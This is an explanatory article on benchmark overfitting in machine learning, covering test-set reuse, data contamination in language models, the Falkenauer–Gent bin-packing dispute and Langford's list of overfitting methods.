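# Benchmark overfitting in machine learning, from Falkenauer's "method overfitting" to protected test data

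## What it means to overfit a benchmark

A benchmark in machine learning is a fixed collection of problems with a rule for scoring answers to them. Researchers compare methods by running each system on the same problems and listing the scores in a table, often a public ranking called a leaderboard. People care about the scores as a sign of how well a system will do on similar problems, and rarely need the benchmark problems themselves solved. For example, anyone can download the answers for the 10,000 handwritten digits in the test portion of MNIST, a collection from the 1990s, but researchers use a program's score on them to judge how well it will read other digits.

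Those other digits are an example of a target distribution, which is the range of problems, with their frequencies, that people want to learn about from a benchmark result. A method overfits a benchmark when it scores well on the benchmark but less well on the target distribution. The computer scientist Emanuel Falkenauer called one form of this "method overfitting" in 1998, and Shimon Whiteson and colleagues formally defined the general problem in 2011.

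### Training, validation and test sets

A learning program adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs agree with a set of worked examples, called the training set. Its score on those examples is almost no evidence of how well it will do on new ones. A program that simply stored every training example would score 100% on them but have to guess at anything new. Researchers therefore score the finished model on examples held back from training, called the test set or holdout.

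Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, trace what may be the first use of a shared benchmark to a set of 1,800 characters that Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky collected from 50 writers at Bell Labs around 1959. Woody Bledsoe, at Sandia Labs, fitted a character-reading method to the samples of 40 writers, tested it on the other 10, and got about 60% of the characters wrong. Chao Kong Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation, used the same division of the data and reduced the error rate to 41.7%. Using the same division made the two results comparable, which is the main benefit of a benchmark.

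The people who build the system also have to make choices that training does not settle, such as how large the model should be, how long to train it, and which algorithm to use. If they make these choices by comparing test scores, they have used the test examples to build the model. So they commonly set aside a third portion of the data, the validation set, for comparisons during development, and save the test set for the end. A well-known textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman advises keeping the test set in a "vault" until then. Hardt and Recht call this advice safe but very far from modern practice, in which researchers often run tens of thousands of evaluations on a popular test set.

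A test score estimates performance on new data for the same reason that a random poll estimates the opinion of a country. Researchers want to know a model's expected error, which is its average error over the whole distribution the examples come from. They can observe its empirical error, the average over the examples in the test set. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), the empirical error is a valid measure of the expected error if the test data are independent of the models, the examples are independent draws from the same distribution, and there are enough of them.

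These conditions concern only the source of the test examples, which may be narrower than the target distribution. The version of the ImageNet picture collection that researchers use as a benchmark has 1,000 categories, and Hardt and Recht count 118 dog breeds among them. Even a precise score on it estimates performance only on pictures with that mix of subjects. Treating the score as a measure of image recognition in general requires a further argument that ImageNet's pictures are representative of pictures in general.

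### How precise a test score is

An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives the precision of a test score for any model and any distribution. Suppose that a designer fixes a model before anyone looks at the test set, and that the test set has n examples. The probability that the measured error rate differs from the true one by t or more is then at most

2 · exp(−2nt²).

Setting this to 5% and solving for t gives t = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n). For n = 10,000, t is 0.0136, so one can be 95% confident that the score is within about 1.4 percentage points of its true value. Halving that margin takes four times as many examples. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification* points out that many popular test sets have about 10,000 examples, yet researchers publish thousands of papers a year that treat improvements of a point or less as important.

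By the union bound, the chance that at least one of k models' measurements is off by t or more cannot exceed the sum of the k separate bounds, 2k · exp(−2nt²). With 10,000 examples and 1,000 models, all fixed in advance, the margin that holds for every model at once with 95% confidence is about 2.3 points, compared with 1.4 for a single model. For a million models it would be 3.0. The margin grows slowly because k enters the formula for t only through its logarithm.

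That margin still leaves room for luck, and choosing the best score means choosing the luckiest. Suppose 100 classifiers answer 1,000 yes/no questions by tossing a coin. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, and their measured accuracies scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.25/1,000), or about 1.6 points. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best coin-tosser will score about 54%. On 1,000 new questions it will average 50% again, even though nobody cheated or adjusted anything. A score of 54% is unimpressive as the best of 100 trials, since the union bound for this case allows a deviation of 6.4 points, but it might well impress someone who heard only about the winner, because a single coin-tosser does that well only about once in 160 attempts.

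### Why the guarantee fails once scores guide design

Both calculations assume that the designer fixes every model before the first test. In practice, designers test a model, use the score to decide what to change, and test again on the same data. This is called adaptive reuse. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives as examples tuning a model's settings and the ImageNet competition, in which entrants tested on the same held-out pictures many times. In a 1973 textbook that Hardt and Recht quote, Richard Duda and Peter Hart had already called this "training on the testing data" and warned that it often goes unnoticed until new test samples arrive.

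When a designer chooses each model after seeing earlier scores, the union bound has to cover every model the designer might have tested, not just the ones actually tested. On 10,000 questions, the first score can take 10,001 values, and each could lead to a different second model. Hardt and Recht describe the process as a tree that branches at every test and may contain as many as (n + 1)^k models after k tests on n questions. For 1,000 tests on 10,000 questions, the margin is about 68 percentage points, too wide to be a useful guarantee, compared with 2.3 points for 1,000 models fixed in advance.

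Hardt and Recht also show that scores can actually go wrong, which a useless guarantee alone does not prove. Their procedure tests many random guessers, discards all that score 50% or less, and has the survivors vote on each question. Every survivor is right on slightly more than half of the test questions, and voting combines these small advantages, though the vote is still a guess on new questions. With 1,000 guessers and 1,000 questions, the vote will score about 72% on the test set, 22 points above its true accuracy. For 1,000 models fixed in advance, the union bound on this gap would be about 7 points.

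No serious researcher develops models this way. The recipe shows how bad adaptive reuse can get, but determining its usual effect requires measurements on real benchmarks.

### What people overfit

The word "overfitting" covers three different faults, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

A model overfits when its parameters fit chance patterns in the training examples. The extreme case is a program that stores every example. An overfitted model does well on the training set and badly on the test set, so an ordinary test set is enough to detect the problem.

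A method is everything the designer decides, including the algorithm, its settings and the way it represents a problem. Someone who spends years refining an algorithm on the same few dozen problems may produce one that suits those problems and few others. Retraining it on new examples does not help, because the specialisation is in the algorithm, not the learned parameters. Detecting the specialisation requires testing the algorithm on problems that played no part in its design.

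A reported result can be wrong even when neither the model nor the method is specialised to the benchmark. The coin-tosser with 54% is no more specialised than the other 99, and its score misleads because someone picked it out after the scores were known. Selective reporting, or testing many variants, measures or datasets and publishing only the best result, has this effect whether or not anyone intends it. Readers can correct for the effect if the researchers disclose all their trials, and the researchers can remove it by testing the winner again on fresh data.

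### How test information reaches a designer

A designer needs information about a test set to fit a system to it. Scores provide some of that information, and adaptive reuse relies on this feedback. Scores do so even when the test set is hidden, meaning that developers cannot see its examples or answers. Suppose a server holds the answers to 1,000 yes/no questions and returns an exact score for each submitted set of answers. A contestant can work out the whole answer key in about 1,000 submissions by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score goes up or down.

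Designers can also overfit a benchmark by choosing an algorithm or practice problems to match what they know about the test problems. This requires neither a score nor a copy of the questions in the training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that one language model may outscore another only because it has had more exposure to the test task. Its remedy is to train every model on the task before comparing them.

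The remaining way to overfit a benchmark is contamination, which means that the training data contains test questions or answers, exact or rephrased. Language models are especially prone to it because they learn from text gathered across the web. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists how contamination usually happens. Automatic collection picks up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its problems. Question-and-answer sets used in later stages of training include items similar to those in the test. Some developers also include the test on purpose.

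*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) extends the term further, to "domain-level" contamination, where the training examples only come from the same distribution as the test. That seems too broad. By this standard, Bledsoe's 40 writers contaminated the other 10, and every training set made by randomly dividing a collection contaminates its test set. Such data reveal no test questions, though they do give a model practice at that kind of question, which is a problem when people take the score as evidence about something wider.

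NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports contamination in the narrower sense. NVIDIA searched the data it was considering for the later training stages of two language models and found matches for a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a benchmark of competition mathematics. It removed the contaminating samples before training. Some were Chinese translations that asked for a slightly different quantity, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator, and shared almost no wording with the original. Searching for shared strings of words is a poor way to find such copies. When NVIDIA tested deliberately altered copies of tasks from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, string matching found 26% of them and a language model acting as judge found 87.5%.

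Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured how leaked questions affect a score. They trained small language models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, the larger benchmark from which MATH-500 comes. Up to 10 copies made little difference to the share of correct answers, but at around 100 copies it rose sharply to its ceiling. When they reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, it fell to the level of the uncontaminated models, which was close to zero. The gain came from memorization, as might be expected, since the largest of these models had 344 million parameters, against 120 billion in Nemotron 3.5 Super, and could hardly solve a competition problem any other way. The experiment does not rule out that a model that already has some mathematical skill might learn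 something more generally useful from a leaked problem.

### Why it matters for judging AI progress

Developers publish benchmark scores with each new language model, and researchers, customers and governments rely on them to judge how fast AI is advancing. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) observes that gains in capability become hard to tell from memorisation if the training tasks include test problems or close paraphrases of them. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) demonstrates this using small models of older design, trained on nine of the ten parts of a public test suite, HELM-lite. The T5 models among them scored strongly on those nine parts and significantly worse on the tenth, which they had not seen.

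A new model can overfit a benchmark and still be better than its predecessor on the target distribution, in which case its score exaggerates a real gain. Overfitting does not always change the ranking of models either. If every developer overfits to about the same degree, all the scores are too high but the order of the models is still correct. If some developers have had much more exposure to the test than others, the order may be wrong too. A customer choosing between two models needs only the order to be right, but a government that wants to know whether AI systems can now do a certain kind of work needs the scores themselves to be accurate.

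## Falkenauer and Gent on bin packing, 1996 to 1999

The term "method overfitting" comes from an exchange in the *Journal of Heuristics* between Falkenauer and Ian Gent, a computer scientist at the University of Strathclyde. They disagreed about programs for bin packing, the problem of packing items of given sizes into as few fixed-capacity bins as possible. These programs have no training set and learn no parameters, so only their designers could have fitted them to the benchmark.

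### Falkenauer's algorithm and its benchmark

An instance of bin packing is a list of items and a bin capacity. Nobody knows a fast method that finds the best packing for every instance, so people use heuristics, rules that usually give a good packing but do not guarantee the best one. For example, first fit descending sorts the items from largest to smallest and puts each into the first bin with room for it. Theory gives only limited guidance on how good most heuristics are. Rardin and Uzsoy explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Heuristic Optimization Algorithms* (2001) that researchers have to run them on a collection of instances and compare the results.

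Falkenauer's program, which he published in 1996 after several earlier versions, is a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of packings, combines pairs into new ones, and favours the better packings as parents. Zulawinski (1995), in *The Swapping Heuristic*, a master's thesis at Michigan State University, explains how it works. To combine two packings, the program copies some whole bins from one into the other, empties any old bin that shares an item with the copied bins, and reinserts the leftover items by first fit descending. Falkenauer thought that a well-filled bin was the part of a packing worth passing on.

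The program scores a packing by the average of (fill/capacity)² over its bins. With a capacity of 100, two bins filled to 80 and 60 score (0.64 + 0.36)/2 = 0.50. Rearranging the same items to fill the bins to 100 and 40 raises the score to 0.58. Packings that gather the free space in one bin therefore score higher, and later steps may be able to empty that bin.

This version beat first fit descending but not Silvano Martello and Paolo Toth's procedure, the best at the time. Falkenauer then added a step inspired by it. Before reinserting the leftover items, the program swaps up to three items in a bin for one or two leftover ones if that makes the bin fuller without overfilling it. According to Zulawinski, the program could not have reached its results without this step, which works only for bin packing.

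Falkenauer tested the program on two classes of instances, and the published set has 80 of each. In the uniform class, each bin has a capacity of 150 and the item sizes are random numbers from 20 to 100. In the triplet class, each bin has a capacity of 1,000 and the items come in threes that fill a bin exactly. The first size is between 380 and 490, the second is between 250 and half of the remaining space, and the third takes up the rest. The best packing of a triplet instance leaves no free space, so a single badly filled bin makes that packing impossible.

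On 20 uniform instances with 1,000 items each, Falkenauer's program always reached the minimum, about 400 bins, while Martello and Toth's procedure used two to five more. On 20 triplet instances with 501 items, the minimum was 167 bins, and their procedure used 10 to 21 more. These were strong results, but they did not show that the genetic algorithm was responsible. Zulawinski tried a much simpler heuristic, which takes two bins at a time and redistributes their items to make one of them as full as possible. It also reached the minimum on all 40 instances. It took an average of 20 seconds on the uniform instances and 92 on the triplets, while Falkenauer's program took 7,059 and 1,663. The times come from different machines, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but a faster machine is unlikely to explain a factor of 350. Zulawinski had designed the heuristic as an addition to Falkenauer's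 program, and found that it worked well enough on its own.

Both classes are also limited to bins that hold few items, which suits the program. A bin holds about two and a half items on average in the uniform class and exactly three in the triplet class, and the added step exchanges up to three items at a time. The match may be accidental, but results on these instances are little evidence of how the program would do with bins that hold twenty small items each.

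### Gent settles the open instances

The total size of the items divided by the bin capacity, rounded up, is a lower bound on the number of bins needed. A packing that reaches this bound is optimal. If the best known packing uses more bins, the instance stays open until someone finds a better packing or proves that none exists. Triplet instances cannot be open, because their construction guarantees a perfect packing. Five uniform instances were open after Falkenauer's 1996 article, and his packings of them were conjectured to be optimal.

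Gent (1998), in *Heuristic Solution of Open Bin Packing Problems*, settled all five instances by hand or with very simple heuristics. He found better packings for four and proved the conjecture correct for the fifth. Some of the heuristics he later programmed gave better solutions than Falkenauer's and ran up to 10,000 times faster. Gent concluded that the five instances seemed easy and advised experimenters to use problems they could reasonably regard as hard.

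The four better packings are very strong evidence, because anyone can check them by adding up the sizes in each bin. They show that Falkenauer's program had missed solutions that a person could find with simple methods. The 10,000-fold speed-up is weaker evidence, because it was the largest and not typical. Five instances also don't show that the other 155 were easy for simple methods, although Zulawinski's results suggested that the largest ones were.

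Gent's success also leaves open whether his heuristics worked well on other problems, because he had looked for ways to solve five particular instances.

### Falkenauer's reply and Gent's answer

Falkenauer (1998) replied in *On Method Overfitting*. He agreed that benchmark problems should be hard, but thought it more important that methods be "useful for more than just 'beating' a particular benchmark". He argued that concentrating on one set of benchmark problems can easily lead to publications that do little to help people solve practical problems.

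For example, suppose that bins hold 100 and a rule repeatedly packs any three items that fill a bin exactly. Given items of 48, 40, 35, 27, 25 and 25, the rule can pack 48 + 27 + 25 and 40 + 35 + 25, which takes two bins. First fit descending uses three, because it puts 48 and 40 together and the last 25 then fits in neither of the first two bins. If the items are instead 60, 60, 30 and 30, first fit descending puts one 30 with each 60 and uses two bins. No three of these items add up to 100, so the triple rule packs nothing.

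On a benchmark of exact triples, the triple rule could easily outperform first fit descending, although it is useless for most real packing jobs. New test instances generated in the same way would also be exact triples and would not expose the fault, so the test has to include instances constructed differently.

Gent answered in *A Response to "On method overfitting"* (Gent, 1999) that "if special-purpose methods can be overfitted to benchmarks, so can general methods." Falkenauer's own program, a genetic algorithm, shows how this could happen. People apply genetic algorithms to many kinds of problem, but a designer still has to choose how the algorithm represents and combines solutions and what extra steps it takes, and can fit those choices to a benchmark.

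This argument concerns what can happen and does not prove that Falkenauer's program was overfitted. Only a test on instances he had not used, such as a shipping company's orders, could show whether it was.

Falkenauer's objection seems right as a warning about methods, but it does not show that the five instances were hard. A heuristic that works nowhere else can still show that a particular problem was easy. Easy benchmarks and overfitted methods are separate faults. An easy benchmark makes it hard to tell good methods from bad ones, while overfitting makes a method look better than it is and can occur on a hard benchmark too.

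### Was Falkenauer first?

Several researchers had raised parts of the problem before 1998. Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, made a point about machine learning that resembles Gent's about bin packing. He compared C4, a leading decision-tree learning program, with rules that look at only one attribute of each example. A rule that considers only smell, for instance, separates edible from poisonous mushrooms with 98.4% accuracy, against 100% for C4. On 14 of the 16 datasets, the one-attribute rules were on average only 3.1 percentage points less accurate than C4. C4's added complexity helped more on the other two, and on one of them it scored 99.2% against 67.6%. Most of these popular datasets were therefore too easy for a sophisticated program to have much advantage, but this finding does not show that methods were overfitted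 to them.

One of Holte's experiments bears on overfitting. To find an upper limit for one-attribute rules, he used the test set to pick the best rule that his program had constructed. Average accuracy rose by 3.6 points. On a dataset of 57 examples, about 19 of which served as the test set, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 87.4%. Some of this gain may have come from better rules, but some must be luck, as it is for the best of 100 coin-tossers. Holte presented the figures as an optimistic bound, not as ordinary accuracy.

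Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, came much closer to Falkenauer's idea. Hooker observed that new benchmark problems usually appear in an article about a new algorithm, and that the article would probably not have appeared if the algorithm had done badly on them. So the problems that enter the collection tend to be ones that existing algorithms solve well. Once researchers accept the collection as standard, a new algorithm with different strengths will do poorly on it, and its inventor may never publish it. In Hooker's words, "problems begin to design algorithms." This can happen even when researchers are honest and no one tunes a program to the benchmark, because problems and algorithms tend to be published only when the results are good.

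Hooker proposed replacing races between algorithms with controlled experiments, in which a researcher generates groups of problems that differ in one characteristic, such as size, and measures how it affects performance. Falkenauer had done something similar earlier, when he varied the amount of free space left by the best packing and recorded how often his program found an optimal solution. Such an experiment shows where a method starts to fail, which a total score on a fixed set of instances does not.

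In 1997 Steven Salzberg warned that when many researchers tune and compare algorithms on the same public datasets, some of the apparent improvements will be due to chance. Duda and Hart had warned about reusing test data more than twenty years earlier.

Hooker had described the fault three years before Falkenauer, in the same journal, but Falkenauer may well have been the first to call it "method overfitting". Gent cited both Hooker and Holte in his answer to Falkenauer. The name did not spread widely. The MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, lists only seven works that cite *On method overfitting*, although Whiteson and colleagues credited Falkenauer when they took up the problem in reinforcement learning.

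The habit Hooker criticised has lasted longer. In their report on a later seminar about benchmarking heuristics, Kerschke, Auger and colleagues complain that authors more often than not pick the problems, time limits and rival algorithms that make their own algorithm look good.

### What became of the instances

Researchers still use Falkenauer's 160 instances. EURO's *Data sets* page for operational researchers lists them as eight files alongside several newer collections. Falkenauer's instances have become much easier to solve. A simple greedy rule, which never revises a choice, now packs more than 91% of the uniform instances optimally.

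In 2025 a backtracking program on an ordinary laptop solved all 80 instances of the triplet class, long considered difficult, in 1.18 seconds. The program filled bins with triples one after another and undid choices that failed. Two instances took almost all of that time, and the other 78 together took less than a tenth of a second. A second version, which repaired incomplete packings by adding and removing triples, took 2.39 seconds for the whole class but solved those two easily. An instance that is hard for one method may therefore be easy for another, which makes Gent's advice to test on hard problems more difficult to follow than it sounds.

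The program is also the kind of special-purpose method that Falkenauer objected to. It works only where a designer can list in advance which groups of three items may fill a bin. In earlier tests, a well-regarded exact method for general bin packing averaged 24.7 seconds per triplet instance. The laptop's time is therefore good evidence that the triplet instances are easy, but it provides little evidence about progress on bin packing as a whole.

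One way to keep an old benchmark in use is to generate new instances like the old ones. *Bin Packing Problem Instances*, a collection at Edinburgh Napier University, includes 3,968 instances whose parameters come from 1,370 earlier ones. A program fitted to the quirks of individual old instances would lose its advantage on the new ones, but a program fitted to the general pattern, such as the triple rule, would keep it.

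Language models now write packing heuristics too, and some of this work uses Falkenauer's instances. In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, a language model repeatedly rewrites short programs and the system keeps those that score best. Its packing programs had to place each item before seeing the next. The researchers ran the search on newly generated instances, then tested the resulting programs on Falkenauer's four files of uniform instances, but not on his triplets. The search therefore could not fit the published instances one by one, the way language models have fitted the test cases for some GPU programs. It could still fit the uniform pattern of item sizes, and good results on all four files would not show whether it had.

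## Langford's eleven methods of overfitting, 2005

In 2005 the machine learning researcher John Langford published *Clever Methods of Overfitting* on his blog, Hunch.net. The post lists eleven ways researchers make their systems look better than they are, with a remedy for each. Its scope is much wider than that of the dispute between Falkenauer and Gent, which concerned one family of programs and one set of instances. The website KDnuggets republished the list in 2015 as *11 Clever Methods of Overfitting and how to avoid them*, calling it a classic.

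### The list

Langford used "overfitting" for "over-representing the performance of systems", not only for models that memorise their training data, and he distinguished two styles of it. One is overstating how well a system does on a particular dataset, for instance by choosing its settings on the test examples. The other is overstating, usually by implication, how well a method will do on future datasets. This can happen even when every published score is accurate, for instance if a researcher reports only the datasets on which the method won.

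| Method | How it inflates a result | Langford's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional overfitting | The researcher trains a complex predictor on too few examples. | Hold out untouched test examples, use a simpler predictor, get more training data or combine many predictors. Reject papers that do this. |
| Parameter tweak overfitting | The researcher chooses the algorithm's settings, or the features it uses, by their test scores. | The same as for traditional overfitting. |
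| Brittle measure | The researcher uses a measure that is easy to overfit, such as entropy, mutual information or leave-one-out cross-validation. | Prefer less brittle measures. |
| Bad statistics | The researcher claims more certainty than the data allow, for example by treating cross-validation errors as independent. | Don't do it, and reject papers that do. |
| Choice of measure | The researcher reports whichever measure flatters the method. | Use a standard measure, such as the one the problem itself suggests. |
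| Incomplete prediction | The system leaves part of the answer open, and a person fills the gap. | Reject papers that do this. |
| Human-loop overfitting | A person who has access to the test examples guides the choice of algorithm. | Keep the test examples away from that person. |
| Data set selection | The researcher reports only datasets on which the algorithm does well. | Use standard datasets, and choose them without using the test set. Good contest results cannot come from this. |
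| Reprobleming | The researcher alters the problem so that the method does better on it. | Discount such papers, and specify problems clearly. |
| Old datasets | The researcher designs an algorithm to improve on datasets that have been public for years. | Prefer simple algorithms, and give newer datasets more weight. |
| Overfitting by review | Ten people submit papers, and the conference accepts the one with the best result. | Trust confidence claims less at conferences that reject most papers. Some people also suggest publishing poor results. |

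An example of choice of measure is a rise in accuracy from 90% to 91%, which a researcher can report as a gain of one point or as a 10% cut in errors. The second sounds much better. Reprobleming can happen by accident, as when someone tests a stock-price predictor by cross-validation, which ignores the order of the data. The predictor then learns from later prices and predicts earlier ones. Langford pointed out in the comments that a company with a later share price must have survived, which nobody could have known at the earlier date.

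"Old datasets" comes closest to Falkenauer's method overfitting, because designers shape the algorithm to familiar data. Langford noted that withholding the test examples slows this but doesn't stop it. "Choice of measure", "data set selection" and "overfitting by review" are forms of selective reporting. "Bad statistics" is a separate problem, in which the score may be right and only the stated certainty wrong. A definition of overfitting that covers all of these suits a checklist for reviewers, but repairing a particular benchmark requires knowing which of these faults it has.

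Langford wrote that he had seen all eleven methods in use. He admitted using reprobleming and old datasets, and thought he might have taken part in overfitting by review. He added that some of the methods are very difficult to avoid. This is useful testimony from an experienced researcher, but the post contains no measurements of how common each method is or how much it inflates results.

### Overfitting by review in numbers

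The effect of accepting only the paper with the best result can be calculated in the same way as for the best of 100 coin-tossers. Suppose ten teams each submit a paper on a new method with a true accuracy of 80%, and each team tests its method once on its own 1,000 examples. The measured accuracies have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.26 percentage points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the accepted paper will report about 82%. On new data, its method's accuracy will fall back to 80%.

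A reader of the accepted paper cannot detect the problem. For m independent methods of equal accuracy, the chance that none gets more than x answers right is P(X ≤ x)^m, where X is the number that a single method gets right. Each of these methods has about a 6% chance of scoring 82% or more, but the chance that at least one of ten does so is about 46%. Selecting the best score also makes confidence intervals less reliable. A 95% interval around a single score lies entirely above the true accuracy about 2.5% of the time, but an interval around the best of ten scores does so about 22% of the time. This supports Langford's advice to trust such intervals less when a conference rejects most papers.

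Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, apply the formula to whole research fields. A field's state of the art is usually the highest score anyone has observed, which is a biased estimate of how the best method would do on new data. The bias can be large when the test is small. For example, if 1,000 people each answer 20 questions by tossing a coin, there is an 18% chance that at least one gets 90% or more right.

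Real papers depart from these assumptions. Methods that train on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, as Møllersen and Holsbø point out, so if they also share a test set, their scores will differ less and the best one will be less inflated. If the methods differ in quality, the winner's lead will be partly real. But authors also select results before they submit, which adds to the inflation. Boulesteix (2010), in *Over-optimism in bioinformatics research*, imagines ten teams trying a promising method that is in fact no better than existing ones. Eight teams find this out and write nothing. The ninth happens on a dataset where the method wins, and the tenth adjusts the method until it wins on that team's data. The literature then contains only the two favourable papers.

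### Should researchers publish failures?

The first comment under Langford's post came from an anonymous researcher who had twice tried to report an algorithm's performance realistically. Reviewers had rejected the paper both times, for "unfinished methods" or "disappointing results". Langford replied that people who use these tricks fool themselves as well as others, and end up with techniques that fail on new problems. He advised testing on many datasets and taking the long view, which may be good career advice but does not change what reviewers reward.

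Another commenter, Aleks Jakulin, proposed an index of negative results, so that researchers could learn which approaches do not work. Langford doubted it would help. He had visited a workshop on negative results at a leading machine learning conference in 2002 and thought the workshop had not worked well. He argued that negative results are too easy to produce, because learning algorithms often fail even on simple-looking problems and there are many ways to prove that learning is impossible in the worst case.

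Five years later, Boulesteix took the opposite view, arguing that journals almost force authors to make their results look positive if they systematically exclude negative ones. She wanted journals to occasionally publish well-designed studies of sensible ideas that had disappointed. Her proposal partly answers Langford's objection, because most easy failures would not qualify. She conceded that deciding which failures deserve publication is subjective.

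Langford's objection is strongest against full papers about failures. But to correct for "overfitting by review", readers need only know how many methods competed and what they scored. A public index could record that in one line per method. It would be harder to get people to register results that don't benefit them.

### The dispute over cross-validation

Most of the long discussion under the post concerned cross-validation, a way of testing a model when data are scarce. The researcher divides the data into K parts, called folds, trains on all but one, tests on the remaining one, and repeats this until every fold has been used for testing. The average of the K scores is the estimate of performance. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each fold is a single example.

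Langford had called leave-one-out brittle, and in a follow-up post, *Problem: Cross Validation*, he gave an extreme case. Suppose every label is 0 or 1 at random, so nothing can predict it. A learning rule predicts 1 if the training labels contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. If the whole dataset has an even number of 1s, removing a 1 leaves an odd number and the rule predicts 1, while removing a 0 leaves an even number and the rule predicts 0, so the rule is right every time. If the dataset has an odd number of 1s, the same reasoning makes it wrong every time. The rule's true error rate is 50%, but the leave-one-out estimate is either 0% or 100%, however many examples there are.

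A commenter called this example pathological and said that, in practice, leave-one-out error usually tracked the error on held-out data quite closely. Langford agreed but found the example's existence worrying. He offered a more ordinary rule that predicts whichever label is more common in the training data. When the two labels are exactly balanced, leaving out an example puts its label in the minority, so the rule is always wrong. With 100 random labels, this happens about 8% of the time. Even a plausible rule can therefore fail this way, though less often as the data grow.

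Jakulin and Langford then argued about error bars. Jakulin reported an accuracy of 0.78 ± 0.04 on a medical dataset. He said the 0.04, the standard deviation across folds, showed how much the result depended on the way he had split the data. Langford replied that readers would mistake the figure for a confidence interval. The training sets of different folds share most of their examples, so their results are not independent. He compared the practice to judging two racing cars from a single race and counting the position of each wheel as separate evidence.

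*No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) supports Langford on this point. It proved that no formula estimates the variance of a cross-validation score without bias for every distribution, and that simple formulas can grossly underestimate it. Langford still wanted to use cross-validation. *Beating the Holdout*, which he wrote with two colleagues, had shown that under mild conditions cross-validation is more accurate than a single test on one fold's worth of data. Nobody knows in general how much more accurate it is, so he suggested the interval that one fold alone would justify. With 1,000 examples, ten folds and an accuracy of 78%, that is about ±8 points, compared with ±2.6 for 1,000 independent test examples. He admitted that few people would be happy with such wide intervals. Jakulin's standard deviation is still useful for describing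 how much the score varies between splits, but it is not a margin of error.

Langford had also seen people quickly overfit badly when they combined leave-one-out with feature selection (choosing which measurements a model may use). A commenter called rif objected that the real problem was reusing the same validation data many times, which would cause trouble with any held-out set. Langford agreed, but said leave-one-out made the problem worse because reuse could more easily produce large errors in the estimate. Both were describing a form of parameter tweak overfitting. Later researchers measured how much harm it does.

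### Tuning on small datasets, 2010

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, studied kernel ridge regression, which classifies an example by its similarity to the training examples. In its simple form, one setting controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. A more flexible form has a separate setting for each input feature. Making these settings equal gives the simple form, so with ideal settings the flexible form can never do worse.

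Cawley and Talbot tuned both forms by leave-one-out error on thirteen small benchmarks. The flexible form usually looked better during tuning and then did worse on the test data. On a heart-disease benchmark with 170 training examples, its leave-one-out error measure fell from 42.6 to 37.0, while its error rate on test data rose from 16.7% to 22.8%. The flexible form was significantly better on only one of the thirteen. Its extra settings gave the tuning procedure more ways to fit chance patterns in the sample.

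This makes the model worse, but a test set still measures its error accurately as long as the test data are not used in the tuning. Cawley and Talbot examined a common shortcut, in which researchers choose the settings once on all the data and then run cross-validation with those settings fixed. The shortcut made the error rate look lower than repeating the tuning inside each fold did, by between 0.02 and 1.19 points on all thirteen benchmarks, even though there were only two settings to tune. The largest bias, on a breast cancer benchmark, was more than five times the difference between the best and worst of three classifiers in a fair comparison.

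Another shortcut changed the ranking of the methods. Researchers often tuned on the first five of 100 divisions of the data and used the median settings for all 100. On the heart-disease benchmark, this lowered the apparent error of kernel ridge regression by 1.01 points but that of the Gaussian process classifier by only 0.27. The Gaussian process classifier was slightly ahead when Cawley and Talbot repeated the tuning for every division, but kernel ridge regression was clearly ahead under the shortcut. The shortcut helped most where the tuning was least reliable. Reusing test examples was only part of the cause, because taking a median also smooths out tuning mistakes, and an experiment with completely separate test data still showed a bias.

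In *Over-optimism in bioinformatics*, Jelizarow, Guillemot and colleagues (2010) deliberately made a poor method look good. The method, which had no real advantage over existing ones, predicted a patient's condition from gene activity and a database of genes that work together. They tried it on four datasets with three ways of selecting genes, four numbers of genes to keep, and ten variants of the method, then picked the best combination for each dataset.

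On the smallest dataset, with 22 samples, the original version had error rates between 15.9% and 27.4%, depending on how the genes were selected. The best variant had an error rate of 12.9%. The combinations that had won on the other three datasets gave errors of 18.0%, 22.1% and 27.4% on this one. On the largest dataset, with 286 samples, the best combination gave an error of 34.2%, and the winners from the other datasets gave between 34.5% and 38.4%. Not all of these differences are luck, because a combination may really suit one dataset better than another. A paper that reported only the winning combination on one dataset would still mislead anyone who wanted to use the method elsewhere.

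Jelizarow and colleagues also found that authors can make an improvement look larger by reporting only comparisons with weaker methods, a trick Langford doesn't list separately. On the 22 samples, the error of their tuned method was 26.9 points lower than that of support vector machines, a standard technique, but only 1.7 points lower than that of a closely related method that did not use the gene database.

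### How often tuning backfires

These demonstrations used small datasets, and Jelizarow and colleagues were trying to produce a misleading result. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), Schneider, Bischl and Feurer looked at how often ordinary tuning goes wrong. They reanalysed records from seven large studies in which a program had tried many configurations (combinations of settings) and kept the one with the best validation score.

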